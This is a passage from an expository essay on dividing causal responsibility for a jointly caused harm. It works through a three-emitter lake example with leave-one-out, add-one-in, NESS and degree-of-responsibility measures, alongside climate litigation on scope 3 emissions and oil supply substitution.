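# Dividing responsibility for a harm that many acts cause together

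## What it means to divide a jointly caused harm

Many harms have more than one cause. For example, a worker who smokes and breathes asbestos dust develops lung cancer, or hundreds of companies emit the same greenhouse gas and a coastline floods. Dividing such a harm means assigning a share of it to each contributing act, or to each actor if all of an actor's acts are counted together. Epidemiologists divide diseases this way, and courts divide damages.

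Dividing responsibility for a harm that has already happened is different from asking how much a cause raises a risk. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with lung cancer figures from 1986. The risk was 0.12 percent for workers with neither exposure, 0.95 percent for those who only smoked, 0.67 percent for those who only worked with asbestos, and 4.51 percent for those who did both. Smoking alone therefore adds 0.83 percentage points and asbestos alone adds 0.55, a sum of 1.38, but both exposures together add 4.39. About 3 percentage points, two thirds of the total risk for workers with both exposures, appear only when the two are combined.

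Those four numbers do not determine how much of a sick worker's cancer to attribute to smoking. One natural test is whether the worker would have stayed healthy without a given exposure. Both exposures can pass that test, and Luo and colleagues warn that the resulting shares can then sum to well over 100 percent. The same problem arises in public health statistics for whole populations, where a standard measure is the attributable fraction, the share of all cases that would disappear if a given exposure did. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions for several exposures may add up to more than 100 percent of cases.

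### Additive and non-additive harm

Shares are easiest to calculate if every act does the same fixed amount of harm. The total is then that amount times the number of acts, and each act's share is the fixed amount. Whether this works depends on how the acts combine. The geneticist Lewontin (2006) gives two cases in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, you can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd.

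A harm is additive when, for every subset of the acts, the harm they cause together equals the sum of what each would cause alone. Any other harm is non-additive. Physics has clear examples of additivity. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) opens with the question of whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because Newton's law gives the force due to mass, Coulomb's law gives the force due to charge, and the two forces add.

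Air pollution often behaves differently. *Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis* (Clappier, Belis and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example in which fine particles come from homes, farms and factories. Homes and factories emit particles directly, along with gases (nitrogen dioxide from homes, sulfur dioxide from factories) that can form more particles if they react with ammonia. Farms emit only ammonia. Alone, homes produce 100 units of particles, factories produce 100, and farms produce none. Together they produce 300. The extra 100 comes from farm ammonia reacting with the gases, 50 units with the gas from homes and 50 with the gas from factories. Each of these 50s is an interaction term, a part of the harm that appears only when certain acts occur together.

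The farms could be assigned none of the 300, or 50, or 100. Clappier and colleagues distinguish a source's impact from its contribution, which people tend to confuse. Impact is the change in pollution that would follow from cutting the source. Contribution is the source's share of the pollution now in the air. When the harm is additive, the two are equal, so people don't need to specify which one they mean.

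How much this matters in practice varies. Belis, Pirovano and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of source apportionment approaches and analysis of non-linearity*, modelled particle pollution over the Po Valley in northern Italy for 2010. They traced the particles back to their sources, and separately switched sources off in the model to see what changed. The two methods gave nearly the same results for industry and road transport, but switching off farming removed more than twice the amount traced to it in most parts of the map. They also found many situations in which the departure from additivity was negligible for yearly averages. A fixed harm per act is therefore sometimes a fair approximation, but whether it is has to be checked.

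Lewontin wrote that once causes interact, "it becomes conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes" of a single event, which would leave nothing to divide. His example, in which one man mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks, supports only the weaker claim that you can't find each man's share by counting. It doesn't show that every split of their joint wage is equally good. A share in a non-additive harm therefore depends on a rule as well as on the facts, and whoever uses the rule has to defend it. The main candidates are to take one act away and see what changes, to average an act's effect over every order in which the acts could arrive (the Shapley value, from game theory), and to split by some measured quantity such as tonnes.

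### The harm function

All of these rules require a description of how the acts combine. A harm function v provides this description. For every set S of acts, v(S) is the harm that would result if only the acts in S took place. The set with no acts has v = 0. Additivity means that, for every set S, v(S) is the sum of v({i}) over the acts i in S, where {i} is the set containing only act i.

Setting the empty set to 0 means that v counts only harm above the background. In the lung cancer case, this subtracts the 0.12 percent risk that workers with neither exposure faced, so v is 0.83 for smoking, 0.55 for asbestos and 4.39 for both. The background is about 2.7 percent of the risk for a worker with both exposures, and it is not divided between them.

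Game theorists call the same object a cooperative game. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how computer scientists trace a system's behaviour to its causes, defines such a game as a function that assigns a number to every subset of the players and 0 to the empty subset. The number is usually the surplus or cost that the players in the subset can produce by acting together. The mathematics is the same if the players are acts and the number is the harm they cause together.

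Most values of a harm function describe situations that never happened. If three acts took place, we can observe only the harm from all three. The other values come from a model, similar cases elsewhere, or judgement, and they depend on the comparison world, the situation assumed to hold when an act is taken away. Each additional act also doubles the number of sets to evaluate, so three acts have 8 sets and twenty have more than a million. Belis and colleagues ran their two atmospheric models 41 times in all, and still had to limit themselves to a handful of sources because the decomposition needs so many runs.

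### Three emitters and a lake

We can compare the rules using one small example. Emitters A, B and C release 1, 2 and 3 units of a pollutant into a lake, 6 units in all, and the lake loses 36 tonnes of fish.

If every unit killed 6 tonnes no matter what else was in the water, the harm would be additive. A alone would cause 6 tonnes, B alone 12 and C alone 18, which sum to 36, and there would be little dispute about how to divide the harm. The three harm functions below also reach 36 when everybody releases, but none is additive.

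- **Smooth:** the harm is the square of the total release.
- **Threshold:** the harm is 36 if the total release is at least 5, and otherwise 0.
- **Low threshold:** the harm is 36 if the total release is at least 3, and otherwise 0.

| Emitters that release (S) | Total release | v(S), smooth | v(S), threshold | v(S), low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
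| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| A and B | 3 | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| A and C | 4 | 16 | 0 | 36 |
| B and C | 5 | 25 | 36 | 36 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

In all three cases, an observer at the lake would see 6 units in the water and 36 tonnes of dead fish. The cases differ only in the rows that describe what would have happened if the acts had been different.

In the smooth case, each extra unit does more damage the more pollutant is already there. The three emitters acting alone would cause losses of 1, 4 and 9 tonnes, 14 in total. The other 22 tonnes are interaction terms: 4 from A and B together, 6 from A and C, and 12 from B and C. Multiplying the 1 tonne lost to A's single unit by all 6 units would therefore predict a loss of 6 tonnes, a sixth of the actual 36.

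In the threshold case no emitter does any harm alone, and neither does any pair except B and C. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern describe a similar case in *Responsibility and Blame*. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. It would have stood if either person had dumped nothing, yet many people feel that the person who dumped 900 pounds should bear more of the responsibility. The lake example also has emitters of unequal size because the size of an act can differ from the difference it makes.

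In the low-threshold case, the three emitters acting alone would cause harms of 0, 0 and 36, which sum to the total of 36. The harm is still non-additive, because A and B together cause 36 while each alone causes nothing. The definition therefore has to cover every set of emitters. The harm is also overdetermined, meaning that it would still have occurred if any single act had been omitted. Whichever emitter stays away, the other two release at least 3 units and the fish die.

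Philosophers discuss a similar lake case. In Björnsson's *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control* (2010), Alice, Bill and Cecil each pour leftover boat solvent into a lake, none of them knowing about the others. The solvent kills the fish. One person's solvent would have been harmless to them, but two people's would have been enough to kill them.

### Causal share, blame and the duty to pay

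The question "Whose fault is it, and how much?" mixes three things. A causal share is the part of the harm that a rule assigns to an act based on the harm function. Blame is the reproach an actor deserves, which also depends on what they knew, what they cared about and what else they could have done. A duty to pay is an obligation to compensate for some or all of the loss. A legal system may place this duty on a person for reasons that have little to do with the size of their part in the harm, such as who still has money.

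Chockler and Halpern give a case in which responsibility and blame differ. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. Only the man with the live bullets caused the death, so on their measure he has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10 because, as far as he knew, his shot had that chance of killing the prisoner. A child who pokes at a trigger out of curiosity and kills his father may have full causal responsibility and no blame.

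Björnsson gives another reason to keep them separate. Nearly everyone he asked held Alice, Bill and Cecil responsible for the dead fish, though none of them could have saved the fish by acting differently. He then replaced two of the polluters with poison that forms naturally in the mud and would have been enough to kill the fish by itself. In this version, Adam pours in his solvent as recklessly as the others did, but most people hesitate to hold him responsible for the dead fish. A harm function can't capture that difference, because it uses only the amount of poison from each source and the effect of the total, and treats natural and human sources alike.

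A person's share of the payment can also differ from their causal share of the harm. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a 100-dollar bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If Billy has no money, Chockler and Halpern note, American tort law can let the owner recover the full 100 dollars from Suzy, even if her causal share is less than 100 percent. This is joint and several liability, under which, as *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) explains, each defendant can be liable for all the damages.

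The subject here is the causal share, and the other two draw on it. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) treats it as plausible that a person should be punished or owe compensation for an outcome only if they are responsible for it, and it bases partial responsibility on partial causal contribution. However, the philosopher Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's moral responsibility does not always divide among its members. Someone who agrees with him can still ask how much of the harm each member's act accounts for, and will need an answer if individuals have to pay for the harm.

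Dividing a harm among millions of delegations is much harder than dividing it among three emitters. A delegation here means a person or institution handing a decision or task to an AI system. Suppose that a great many delegations together cause people to lose control over society, and somebody wants to know how much of that loss to attribute to one of them, such as a bank's choice to let a model approve its loans. Nobody could write out the table for millions of acts. Even the total loss is a forecast, whereas people can measure the bottom row of the lake's table.

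## Fixing the harm, the list of acts and the comparison world

Two people who agree on every fact about the lake and use the same formula can still give emitter A different shares, because they built different harm functions. Before calculating, each person has to decide which outcome to measure, whose acts to list, what would have happened in place of each act, and whether the other contributors would have reacted. They also have to decide whether the share describes the past or guides a future choice.

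### Which outcome to measure

A harm can be an event that either happens or doesn't, an amount, or a probability. In the smooth case, where the harm is the square of the total release, the lake loses 36 tonnes of fish with all three emitters and 25 without A, so A's absence would save 11 tonnes. Now suppose the harm is the closure of the fishery, which a regulator orders if the lake loses at least 30 tonnes. The fishery would have stayed open if any one emitter had stayed away, so all three are in the same position, though C released three times as much as A. If the closing level is 20 tonnes instead, A's absence would not have kept the fishery open, because B and C alone kill 25 tonnes.

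Probabilities matter when the result depends partly on luck. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, describe a bystander who sees a stranger drowning and hesitates. With probability p the stranger drowns during the delay. Otherwise the bystander gets a second chance and takes it. If the harm is the death, a lucky bystander has no share, because nobody died. If the harm is the added probability of death, the bystander's share is p. Hiller and Heitzig assign p whether or not the stranger drowns, since the bystander had no control over the luck. This makes sense for judging conduct but is awkward for compensation. If p is 0.3, a lucky bystander would owe compensation for a death that never happened, while an unlucky one would be responsible for only 30 percent of a real death, with nobody responsible for the rest.

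### Who and what goes on the list

The list can contain actors, each with all of its acts, or single acts, and under some formulas splitting one act into several changes the shares. When a product passes through several companies, the same emission can be counted for more than one of them. Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, scope 2 comes from producing the energy it buys, and scope 3 is everything else along its supply chain, including what its customers emit when they burn its fuel. One tonne of carbon dioxide from a truck is therefore scope 1 for the haulage firm and scope 3 for the oil company. *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (39 Essex Chambers, 2025) explains that the UK Supreme Court used this classification in its 2024 Finch judgment.

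Courts increasingly expect producers to count the emissions from burning the fuel they sell. In *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions*, Mayer (2025) recounts how the judges in Finch found the approval of an English oil project unlawful because the environmental assessment had left these emissions out. Sarliève (2026) reports in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* that on 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' burning of its oil and gas. A producer's total can rightly include these emissions, but it should not be added to the users' total, which includes the same tonnes.

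Suppose C's 3 units come from a chemical that a supplier, D, sells to it. If you list D with 3 units as well, the list totals 9 units for a lake that contains 6, and A's part falls from a sixth to a ninth although nothing about A has changed. A harm function avoids this, because the 3 units appear only in sets that contain both C and D. But removing either C or D saves the same 27 tonnes, so adding the two figures gives 54 tonnes, more than the total harm of 36. You can either list one link of the chain or list both and have them share the same 3 units.

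Natural causes can go on the list or into the background. Suppose B's 2 units come from poisonous mud instead of a factory. If the mud is background, the lake would have lost 4 tonnes anyway, which leaves 32 tonnes to divide between A and C, and A acting alone adds 5 tonnes to the loss. If the mud is on the list, all 36 tonnes are divided among A, C and the mud, and A acting alone causes only 1 tonne. Listing the mud describes more fully why the fish died. But if compensation follows this division, the fishermen bear the mud's share, which includes part of the extra damage A and C did by adding to it.

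### What would have happened instead

To take an act away, you have to put something in its place. The emitter might have released nothing, the amount the law allowed, or the amount a normal firm in its position would have released. Suppose each emitter's permit allows 1 unit and a normal firm releases 2. The table gives the tonnes of fish that each change would save in the smooth case. In the first three rows, only one emitter changes its release.

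| Who changes | Releases nothing | Releases 1 unit (lawful) | Releases 2 units (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (actual release 1) | 11 | 0 | −13 |
| B (actual release 2) | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| C (actual release 3) | 27 | 20 | 11 |
| All three | 36 | 27 | 0 |

A is partly to blame for the loss in the first column, has no part in it in the second, and prevented 13 tonnes of loss in the third. In the last column there is no total to divide, since three normal firms would also have released 6 units. In the low-threshold case, where 3 units kill all the fish, three emitters that obeyed their permits would also have killed everything, so the violations by B and C did no harm compared with lawful conduct.

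Measurement can't show which column is right. Releasing nothing is the simplest comparison, but it isn't a realistic alternative for a country's carbon emissions. Hiller and Heitzig's climate example covers 2018 to 2040 and compares continuing at 2017 levels with staying within a per-person share of the remaining carbon budget. That budget is 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which gives a 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C.

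| Billion tonnes of CO₂, 2018–2040 | EU and USA | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2017 levels | 207 | 253 | 391 |
| Within the per-person share | 46.4 | 83.5 | 289.9 |

In the comparison world, the EU and USA therefore cut their emissions by about 78 percent, China by 67 percent and everyone else by 26 percent. A comparison world with equal percentage cuts for everybody would have been much more favorable to the EU and USA. Starting the list of emissions before 2018 would also have changed the comparison, since the 2018 start leaves out everything emitted earlier.

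A more demanding option compares each act with the best conduct available. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate it with two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. They crash if neither stops. The first car's brakes fail to stop it with probability 0.2, the second car's with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib assume that any agent outside the set S acts so as to make the harm as unlikely as possible, which here means braking. The probability of a crash is then 0.12 if both cars brake (0.2 times 0.6), 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first brakes, and 1 if neither does.

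Suppose neither car brakes. The first car's failure to brake adds 0.48 to the probability of a crash if it is counted before the second car's failure, and 0.8 if it is counted after, which averages to 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24, which is less because its brakes would have worked less well. The two scores sum to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the probability of a crash even if both cars brake, and it is assigned to neither. If the comparison world is instead one in which an absent car isn't on the road, a crash requires both cars, and each gets half.

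### Whether the other contributors react

In all these comparisons, the other emitters carry on as before. In practice, if B closes, C may take over some of its customers. Suppose C releases 1 extra unit as a result. The total then falls from 6 to 5 instead of 4, and B's absence saves 11 tonnes of fish instead of 20. If C replaces B completely, B's absence saves no fish.

Oil producers make this argument about the oil they could leave in the ground. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) estimate how much of that oil other producers would replace. Withholding a barrel raises the price, so other producers pump more and buyers use less. For each dollar the price rises, let s be the number of extra barrels other producers supply and d the number of barrels buyers give up. Each barrel withheld then reduces consumption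 by d/(s + d) barrels, which is half a barrel if s and d are equal. Other producers would replace the whole barrel only if buyers didn't respond to the price at all, or if producers would supply any amount at the same price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible.

They estimate that withholding a barrel of oil cuts emissions by roughly 40 to 50 percent of the barrel's life-cycle emissions. Nearly 99 percent of their 1.53 million simulations showed some net cut. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands, for example, causes about 650 kilograms of emissions. Leaving it in the ground prevents about 350 kilograms if the replacement comes from oilfields around the world, and about 280 if it comes from other oil sands.

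The environmental group Milieudefensie asked Dutch judges to make Shell cut its emissions, including scope 3, by 45 percent by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) refused, mainly because it could not turn a global average into a percentage for one company. For instance, if Shell sells gas to a customer who used to burn coal, Shell's scope 3 emissions rise even though global emissions may fall. According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024), the court also found that a scope 3 order would be ineffective, since other companies could take over Shell's buying and reselling. A critic on Verfassungsblog objects that in 2018 the same court dismissed a similar argument from the Dutch state as speculative. The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which is expected to rule in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation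 2026* (2026).

The Hague finding and the estimate by Prest and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different acts. If Shell stops reselling other companies' oil, another trader can sell it, but if Shell stops pumping its own oil, there is less to sell. The Hague judges thought it plausible that meeting the climate goals requires limits on supply as well as demand.

Norway's Borgarting Court of Appeal ruled in November 2025 that the assessment of an oilfield must start from gross emissions, with the net figure after replacement only as a supplement, according to Schjødt's *Norwegian court invalidates PDO approvals over climate assessment*. The judgment (Borgarting Court of Appeal, 2025) puts the gross emissions of Breidablikk, one of the fields in the case, at about 87 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the 40 to 50 percent range applied there, the net figure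 would be roughly 35 to 44 million tonnes. Green (2026) reports in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* that the Norwegian Supreme Court invalidated the approvals for three fields on 13 November 2026.

The definition of v(S) largely rules out counting a rival's extra sales when dividing a harm that has already happened, because those sales would be a further act outside S. If the rival is on the list, its extra sales can't also count as an automatic consequence of someone else's absence. Otherwise B and C could each point to the other, and neither would be responsible for the dead fish. But someone deciding whether to open or close an oilfield needs to include rivals' reactions to forecast the effects correctly.

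### Looking back and looking ahead

Backward-looking responsibility concerns an agent's part in what has happened, while forward-looking responsibility concerns what an agent can still prevent. In the drowning example, before acting, the bystander can make sure that the stranger lives, so Hiller and Heitzig set the forward-looking score at 1. After one hesitation and a lucky rescue, the backward-looking score is only p.

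They represent a situation as a tree of decisions and score agents by differences in the probability of the bad outcome. They treat "nature" as chance if its probabilities are known, and otherwise as something like another agent whose move nobody can predict. They tried four pairs of functions, each with a backward-looking and a forward-looking version, and tested them on small stories.

Hiller and Heitzig's first backward-looking function counts only increases in the probability of harm that is guaranteed whatever the others do. It gives 0 to a person who fires a gun at someone without knowing whether it is loaded, if it turns out to be empty. They reject that result. The second function counts increases in the worst-case probability. It gives 0 to someone who throws a rock at a window without knowing whether another person has already smashed it, because in the worst case the window was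 already broken.

The third function compares the chosen act with the best act available in each scenario the agent could be in, and keeps the largest gap. Both the shooter and the rock thrower now score 1. The fourth subtracts the risk of the least risky act available, so that agents are responsible only for avoidable risk. The two functions give different results when every option might be the wrong one, as when humanity must decide whether to warm the planet without knowing if an ice age is coming. Under the third function humanity is fully responsible whatever it does, and under the fourth it never is. Hiller and Heitzig see no way to avoid both results.

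None of the functions lets agents excuse themselves by pointing to what others will probably do. In a firing squad, each soldier can be nearly certain that somebody else will shoot, but Hiller and Heitzig don't think this should reduce anyone's responsibility. A company that says a rival would have sold the oil anyway is making much the same excuse.

In the climate example, the third and fourth functions agree. The backward-looking scores are 50 percent for the EU and USA and 66 percent for China if they carry on at 2017 levels, and 0 if they cut to their per-person shares. The forward-looking scores are 50 and 66 percent whatever they choose, since these scores describe what was at stake in the choice. The EU and USA's score and China's sum to 116 percent, and the rest of the world has none. The scores measure the risk each group took, so you couldn't use them to split a bill.

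Mu and Najib's scores divide the avoidable part of the probability of harm among the agents. To guide future choices, Mu and Najib subtract a multiple of each agent's responsibility score from its expected payoff and search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. This gives a car that is rewarded for arriving quickly a reason to brake as well. Their worked example of this step needs caution because its formulas give both cars a score of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts the 0.64 and 0.24 they calculated earlier.

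### What to write down before calculating

1. The harm, with its unit, place and period. For the lake, this is tonnes of fish lost.
2. The contributing acts, and whether each entry is one act or everything an actor did. The lake's list is A, B and C, each with its whole release.
3. The link of the supply chain that the list covers. For the lake, this is whoever releases the pollutant, so suppliers and customers are off the list.
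4. The natural causes, and whether they are contributors or background. The lake has none.
5. What each actor does in the comparison world. An absent emitter releases nothing.
6. Whether the others react. The remaining emitters release exactly what they actually released.
7. Whether the share looks back or ahead, and what it is for. For the lake, it looks back, at a loss that has already happened.
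8. Where the values that nobody observed come from. For the lake, they come from one of the three assumed harm functions, and the user has to say which.

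## Counterfactual contribution: taking one act away

The simplest way to connect an act to a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the act. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because it counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have occurred but for that act. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2024) describe the test as the dominant one in modern philosophy, law and economics, but argue that it is inadequate.

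A harm function v turns the yes-or-no answer into an amount. You take one act away, leave the others as they were, and measure how much the harm falls. If N is the set of all the acts, the leave-one-out contribution of act i is v(N) − v(N without i). In the smooth case, A's leave-one-out contribution is the 11 tonnes of fish that would be saved without it. Climate scientists make the same calculation when they rerun a model without one producer's emissions.

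You can also start from a clean lake and add a single emitter. The add-one-in contribution of act i is v({i}), the harm it would cause if it were the only act. For A in the smooth case, this is 1 tonne.

Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, describe both calculations as ways to divide an investment strategy's results among its features, such as a limit on borrowing or a new forecast. With twenty features, either calculation takes only about twenty simulations, rather than one for every possible combination. If the result is additive, both give the same answers, which sum to the total.

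None of the lake's three harm functions is additive, and the methods disagree on all of them. The table gives tonnes of fish.

| Harm function | Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Leave-one-out | 11 | 20 | 27 | 58 |
| Smooth | Add-one-in | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Threshold | Leave-one-out | 0 | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Threshold | Add-one-in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low threshold | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
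| Low threshold | Add-one-in | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

Only the last row adds up to the 36 tonnes that died, and that is a coincidence. A and B get zero in that row, although together they would have killed all the fish without C.

### Why the sums come out too high or too low

In the smooth case, the interaction terms total 22 tonnes: 4 for A and B, 6 for A and C, and 12 for B and C. Removing A eliminates the 1 tonne that A would kill alone and both interaction terms that involve A, or 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 tonnes. Removing B also eliminates the 4 tonnes that A and B cause together, so the leave-one-out method counts them twice. The same happens for every pair, so the sum is the 14 tonnes that the emitters would kill separately plus twice 22, or 58. The add-one-in method considers each emitter alone, so it omits the interaction terms and its sum is 14.

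Something similar happens whenever acts reinforce each other, so that each does more harm the more of the others are present. Leave-one-out measures each act after all the others, where it does the most harm, and add-one-in measures it before any of them, where it does the least. The true total therefore lies between the sums of the leave-one-out and add-one-in contributions. If the emitters are added one at a time, A adds 1 tonne, B adds 8 and C adds 27, for a total of 36. Each of these amounts is at most that emitter's leave-one-out contribution and at least its add-one-in contribution.

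In the threshold case, where the fish die only if the total release reaches 5 units, B and C could each have prevented the whole loss by staying away. Each one's leave-one-out contribution is therefore all 36 tonnes. If both paid for their contributions, the fishermen would collect compensation for 72 tonnes after losing 36.

When acts duplicate each other, the errors are reversed. In an example from Moehle and colleagues, a portfolio's risk is 0.1 with neither of two features, 2.0 with only the first, 1.7 with only the second, and 2.3 with both, so the features together add 2.2. Their leave-one-out contributions are 0.6 and 0.3, which total only 0.9 because each feature adds little once the other is there. Their add-one-in contributions are 1.9 and 1.6, which total 3.5.

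Rescaling the contributions to sum to the actual harm would hide the problem without solving it. In the smooth case, it would give A 19 percent of the loss under leave-one-out and 7 percent under add-one-in. Where every contribution is 0, rescaling cannot make them sum to the harm.

In the low-threshold case, leave-one-out assigns no contribution to any emitter. The lake received 6 units when 3 were enough to kill the fish, so they would have died even if any one emitter had released nothing. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, give an example of an overdetermined rescue. Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three do. By the but-for test, none of them rescued the jogger, because the other two could have lifted the trunk.

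The zeros are still correct as predictions. If A alone had stayed away, no fish would have survived, and someone deciding what A should do may need to know that. But the zeros fail badly as shares of the loss, because if A and C had both stayed away, the lake would have received only 2 units and the fish would have lived.

### The NESS test

The standard repair is to look at smaller groups of the things that really happened. Under the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), an act is a cause if some such group was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the act. The legal scholar Wright (1985) developed the test in *Causation in Tort Law*. Braham and van Hees trace it to a 1959 book by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, and through them to John Stuart Mill. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars considered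 Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's, and that no critic had undermined its central idea.

In the low-threshold case, C's 3 units are enough by themselves, so C passes. A and B together also release exactly 3 units, and both are needed for that pair to be enough, so A and B pass too. All three emitters are causes of the dead fish. The same reasoning makes all three walkers causes of the rescue.

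In the threshold case, A still fails. Only groups containing both B and C reach 5 units, and those groups are big enough without A. This may seem lenient, since A put the same poison in the same lake. Braham and van Hees discuss a vote with the same structure. Five voters hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The voters with 35 and 20 votes and one of the voters with 15 support a harmful proposal. No group needed those 15 votes, so that voter didn't cause the outcome. Braham and van Hees think the voter may still deserve blame, because the vote would have mattered if the others had voted differently, and how they voted was a matter of luck. The same reasoning could apply to A.

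The NESS test gives only a yes or a no, and it works only for a harm that either happens or doesn't. To use it in the smooth case, you would first have to define an event, such as the loss of at least 36 tonnes. All three emitters are necessary for that event, so the test gives the same answer as but-for.

### How far an act is from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for a harm as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the rest of the situation that would make the harm depend on that act. The degree is 1 if the act passes the but-for test, since no changes are needed, and 0 if no changes could make the act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before one voter's choice matters, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 6–5, each of the winner's voters has degree 1.

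In the low-threshold case, A becomes decisive if C stays away, because B's 2 units are then not enough without A's 1. This takes one change, so A's degree is 1/2, and B's is 1/2 for the same reason. C becomes decisive if either A or B stays away, so its degree is also 1/2. In the threshold case, B and C have degree 1 and A has degree 0.

These numbers are not meant as shares of a whole. The three halves sum to 1.5, and the 11 voters' sixths to almost 2. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, although a voter in the larger election may feel that many people share the responsibility.

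Baier and colleagues also object that the formula uses the smallest number of changes that would make an act decisive but ignores how many different sets of changes would do so. C becomes decisive if A stays away, if B stays away, or if both do. A becomes decisive only if C stays away and B doesn't. This arguably makes C more influential, yet A and C both have degree 1/2.

The formula also ignores the size of each act. Chockler and Halpern propose weighting the acts, so that an act's degree of responsibility is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other acts that has to change. With the lake releases as weights, A gets 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4, B gets 2/(2 + 3) = 2/5, and C gets 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. C now has the largest degree, but the three still sum to more than 1 (1.4).

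Their example of the weights, a porch that collapses under one person's 900 pounds of garbage and another's 100, contains a mistake. They give each person a degree of 1/2 and say that the weights would shift responsibility towards the person with the 900 pounds. But the porch could bear 999 pounds, so each load was necessary, and both people have degree 1 under the unweighted definition and the weighted formula alike. The example works if the porch can bear only 99 pounds. Either load alone would then break it, so the unweighted degrees are 1/2 each and the weighted ones are 9/10 and 1/10.

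When one act takes effect before another, the result also depends on what the model records. Suppose that Suzy's rock smashes a bottle just before Billy's accurate throw arrives. A model that records only who threw gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's better model also records whose rock hit, and Billy's degree is then 0. Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether you allow the odd scenario in which she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, then gives a definition of cause that takes account of what is normal or typical. Baier and colleagues see a reason to give Suzy and Billy 1/2 each, because they did the same thing with the same information.

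A harm function, too, records only who acted. If C's release kills the fish on Monday and the pollutant from A and B reaches the lake on Tuesday, the low-threshold table stays the same, and all the methods in this section treat A and B as if their pollutant had arrived in time. Anyone using such a table must first remove late arrivals from the list of acts.

### Counting the sets that need an act

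Braham and van Hees wanted shares that add up to 1. They accept that an act is either necessary to a particular sufficient set or not, but one act may be necessary to more sets than another. They therefore count the sets to which each act is necessary. An act's degree of causation is its count divided by the sum of the counts for all the acts.

In the low-threshold case, five groups are enough to kill the fish: C alone, any of the three pairs, and all three emitters. C is necessary to three of them (C alone, A and C, B and C). A and B are each necessary only to the pair A and B. No emitter is necessary to the group of all three. The counts for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 3, so their shares are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, or 7.2, 7.2 and 21.6 tonnes.

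Many lawyers and philosophers use a stricter NESS test, under which every member of the sufficient set must be necessary. In cases like the lake, the same acts still count as causes, because you can drop the unneeded members from any sufficient set and keep the act in question. But the number of qualifying sets changes. Only two qualify at the lake, C alone and A with B, so each emitter belongs to one set and has a share of 1/3.

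Braham and van Hees reject the stricter count because of cases like this one. A committee of five adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it. Under the stricter count, member 1 belongs to one set and each of the others to three, so member 1 gets 1/13 of the causal contribution and the others get 3/13 each. This gives the smallest share to the only person who could have passed the proposal alone. Under the looser count, member 1 gets 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each.

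The shares can also depend on whether we count firms or actions. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin in a river, and any one of the toxins would have killed all the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. Then firm 1 buys firm 3 and dumps both toxins. If we count firms, each of the two remaining firms now has a share of 1/2, although the river contains the same toxins as before. Braham and van Hees therefore count single actions and add up the shares for each firm's actions, which gives firm 1 a share of 2/3.

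They extend this to different amounts of one toxin by dividing the amounts into equal units. The lake then has six one-unit releases, any three of which are enough. The units are interchangeable, so each gets 1/6, which gives A 1/6, B 1/3 and C 1/2.

The table compares the repairs in the low-threshold case.

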